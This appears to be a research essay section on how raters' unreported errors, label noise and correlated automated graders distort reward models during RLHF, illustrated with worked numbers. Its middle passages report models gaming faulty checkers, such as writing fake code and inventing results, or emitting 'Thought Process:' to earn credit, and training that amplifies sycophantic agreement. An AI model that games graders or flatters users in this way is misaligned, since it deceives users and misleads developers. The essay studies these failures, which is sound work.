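Take a large set of pairs like the warfarin one, each with a blunt correct answer and a charming wrong one. Suppose 60% of raters notice the error and would choose the correct answer, while the other 40% choose the charming one. Now suppose half of those who notice choose the charming answer anyway, because rejecting it would mean writing an explanation. That changes 30 labels in every 100. The table compares this with 30 random mistakes in every 100 labels:

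| What happens | Share choosing the correct answer | Score gap in favour of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who notices acts on it | 60% | +0.41 |
| 30% of labels flip at random | 54% | +0.16 |
| Half of those who notice stay silent | 30% | −0.85 |

Random label flips go both ways and partly cancel out, so they shrink the correct answer's lead but don't erase it until half of all labels have flipped. When raters stay silent about errors, every changed label favors the wrong answer, and the reward model ends up scoring it higher. Collecting more labels helps with random flips because it measures the correct answer's remaining lead more precisely, but when errors go unreported, it only makes the wrong ranking more statistically certain.

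An unreported error does not always distort training. A rater who picks the correct answer without flagging the wrong one has still given the reward model the right label. If both answers contain the same error, choosing either one gives the reward model no information about that error. The choice then depends on style, and without a flag, the pair stays in the training data.

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer without withholding any error they noticed. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another score overall quality. A factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did. Answers that sounded more assertive also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68.

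### How training magnifies the gap

The next stage of training makes high-scoring answers more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version that multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the chances so they add up to one. Here β measures how hard the developer trains on the scores.

Suppose the chatbot initially gives the charming wrong answer 20% of the time, and β is 2. With the scores from the table, training lowers that rate to 10% if everyone who notices the error acts on it and to 15% with the random mistakes, but raises it to 58% with silence.

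Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters on average prefer answers that endorse a user's false belief to answers that correct it, the reward model will favour sycophantic answers, and training on its scores, at least if light, will make the chatbot agree more often. The average has to account for the strength of each preference, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to match people's choices.

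They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they generated several new responses to those questions and kept the one with the highest score, it agreed with the user more often as the number of candidates grew. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced agreement.

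The reward models favoured the truth more often than not. Where they didn't, the experiment doesn't show why. Raters may have recognised a mistake and not reported it, but they may also have believed it themselves or thought it kinder to agree.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu trained two small reward models on a public set of 160,800 human comparisons after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% at random reduced accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other.

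This supports the sceptic, but accuracy was a poor warning signal. For the smaller model, it stayed above 61% with 30% of labels swapped, although the score gap had shrunk to less than half its original size. Wu also used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the choices were no better than random, yet the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

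When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, most of the signal survived, but swapping the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. If raters mostly fail to report their doubts in close cases, the damage could be greater than we would expect from the number of wrong labels.

Labels in real datasets are already noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that software flagged 39% of the human comparisons in the same collection as possibly wrong. These flags are unconfirmed, and people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. But 50 people Wu recruited agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time, so a corruption rate of 16% or more is plausible.

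Wu also tested whether those 50 people would object to a false record of their own choices. After they picked the better of two answers, a page sometimes showed the other answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. Nine people never mentioned a swap during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The questionnaire may have prompted some of them to guess, but their responses are one of the few hints from a rating task that people notice something wrong and don't mention it. Wu points out that noticing a problem without objecting produces the same label as missing it.

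Consistent errors can do less harm than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in how raters used the scale did little harm, but random labels lowered a reward model's score on one benchmark to 0.804 when 25% of labels were random, 0.757 at 50% and 0.532 at 100%. This makes sense because a harsh rater who marks every answer one point lower doesn't change how the answers rank. Failing to report errors does more harm when it depends on what the answer contains, because it then raises some answers above others.

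Research on automated checkers supports the same distinction. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added faults to a checker and used it to train small models on arithmetic. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. So did a checker that consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid the format. But a checker that consistently accepted certain wrong answers did lasting damage.

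*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a model trained with a checker that accepted anything containing the word "python". The model learned to write text that looked like code and make up the result. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Accepting wrong answers therefore seems more dangerous than rejecting correct ones, at least when the model can learn which wrong answers will be accepted.

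Human silence is probably less damaging than that checker. Another fault in the same experiments rewarded wrong answers only half the time, and Gupta and Joshi report that training didn't teach models to exploit it. Raters are also inconsistent, and some will usually object. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family. One Qwen model still scored 72% on a maths test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model's performance collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed.

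### When agreement hides errors

A vendor that sends each answer to several raters can compare what they flag. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers are wrong and each rater flags 24 of them, with no false alarms. This could happen in many ways. For example, each rater might have an independent 30% chance of flagging any given error. Or every rater might have an 80% chance of flagging each of 30 easy errors, while nobody flags the other 50 because they take too long to explain.

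| | Each error has a 30% chance of a flag | Nobody flags the same 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each rater flags | 24 | 24 |
| Cohen's kappa between two raters | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Errors that at least one of ten raters flags | 78 | 30 |

The team with a kappa of 0.28 is better than the team with 0.80, although a vendor would normally be worried by the lower figure and pleased with the higher one. Ten raters from the 0.28 team would together find nearly every error. The raters on the other team agree so well because they all omit the same 50 errors, and hiring a hundred more people like them would not uncover any of those.

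High agreement among raters can't rule out that they all left the same errors unreported. Low agreement isn't good in itself, since careless raters also disagree. Beck and colleagues make a related point about using agreement to judge labels that people reviewed after seeing a machine's suggestion. If everyone saw the same suggestion, agreement may overstate the labels' quality.

### Automated graders as a second check

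For code and mathematics, automated graders can make people's failure to report errors much less important. Fatigue and worries about contracts don't affect these graders, and a developer can run them on every answer. In one test that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule-based checker of maths answers accepted no wrong ones, although it rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

Language models that act as graders are less strict. One accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers in the same test and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. During training with another such grader, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader had been accepting as an answer. Advice about drugs has no code to run, so a developer would probably need a language model grader or a rubric to assess it. A grader following a rubric can't give credit for a warning that the rubric's writer left out.

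Using several automated graders helps less than the number suggests. If n graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent graders. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Five weaker open models, each with two different prompts to make ten graders, were worth about 3.5.

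*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the votes of nine models carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Groups of ten human labels did better, carrying as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli drew those labels at random from a pool of 100 per question and treated the people as interchangeable, so the estimate may not apply to raters who share a vendor, a time limit and a set of instructions.

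Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 grader set-ups were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the combined panel beat each set-up on its own. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 graders to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes.

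A check makes up for missing reports to the extent that its omissions differ from the raters'. A pharmacist who reviews medical answers without seeing the ratings could find many of the errors that raters leave out, while five more generalists working under the same time limit probably couldn't.

### Estimating the errors nobody reported

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back and then catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes this method, called capture–recapture, and notes that people also use it to estimate the number of faults in software.

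For raters, the "fish" are errors. If one rater reports n₁ errors, another reports n₂, and m errors appear in both sets, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

The developer only needs to know which errors each rater found, not the right answers. But the method assumes that every error is equally likely to be reported, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) adds that the two inspectors' findings must be independent.

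Suppose there are 800 errors, and two raters each independently have a 35% chance of reporting any given one. On average, each rater reports 280 errors, 98 of which the other also reports, so the estimated total is 280 × 280 / 98 = 800.

Now suppose half of the errors are easy to report and half are awkward. Each rater reports an easy error with probability 0.6 and an awkward one with probability 0.1. Each still reports 280 errors, 240 easy and 40 awkward. Both raters report the same 148 errors, 144 easy and 4 awkward, so the estimate falls to about 530.

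Between them, the raters have reported 412 different errors, so the developer believes that about 118 remain. In fact, 388 remain. If the raters never reported awkward errors, the developer would estimate a total of 400 errors and believe that 64 remained, when the actual number would be 464.

The estimate is too low when both raters leave the same kinds of error unreported, but it can also be too high when they specialise in different kinds. If one rater found it easy to report the errors that the other found awkward, the overlap would be only 48 and the estimate about 1,630.

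Using more raters doesn't remove the problem. In *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016) estimated how many errors remained from how quickly additional crowdworkers stopped finding new ones. Simple versions of this method were very sensitive to false alarms, because an item that only one person flags looks like a rare error and suggests that many more remain undetected. Counting how often the majority verdict on an item changed gave steadier results. But the method was designed to estimate only the errors that a large enough crowd would eventually agree on, which excludes any that the whole crowd leaves unreported.

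Checking a sample perfectly is more direct, but it works badly when errors are rare. Chung and colleagues looked for duplicate entries in a list of restaurants, where only 106 of 367,653 pairs were duplicates. A 2% sample contains on average about two duplicates, and each one found adds 50 to the estimate, so their samples gave widely different estimates even with perfect checking. A sample would work much better for the model with an 8% error rate, because 500 expert-checked answers would contain about 40 errors.

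### When 20 testers report nothing

Before a launch, 20 testers try a model and none of them reports a particular flaw. Whether that should reassure the developer depends on how readily the testers report what they notice.

Suppose a model has a flaw that each of 20 testers independently has a 30% chance of noticing. If testers report half of the flaws they notice, each has a 15% chance of reporting this one, and the chance that nobody reports it is 0.85^20, or about 4%. If they report only a tenth of what they notice, each has a 3% chance of reporting it, and the chance that nobody does is 0.97^20, or about 54%.

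Suppose the developer initially put the chance of the flaw at 10%, and testers never report a flaw that isn't there. Silence from the more forthcoming team would lower that chance to 0.4%, but silence from the reluctant team would lower it only to 5.7%. It would take about 107 reluctant testers for their silence to be as reassuring as silence from 20 forthcoming ones.

A developer that doesn't know whether its testers report what they notice could check what they reported about other problems. If 20 testers filed dozens of small complaints but didn't mention this flaw, that is better evidence that the flaw is absent than if they had filed nothing. Similarly, the nurses' teams that reported more errors didn't necessarily make more.

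These figures assume that the testers decide independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that a manager has silenced everyone by hinting that bad news is unwelcome. Even with the forthcoming team, the chance of total silence then rises from 4% to 23%, and adding testers cannot bring it below 20%. Adding one tester who doesn't answer to that manager could therefore help more than adding a hundred who do.
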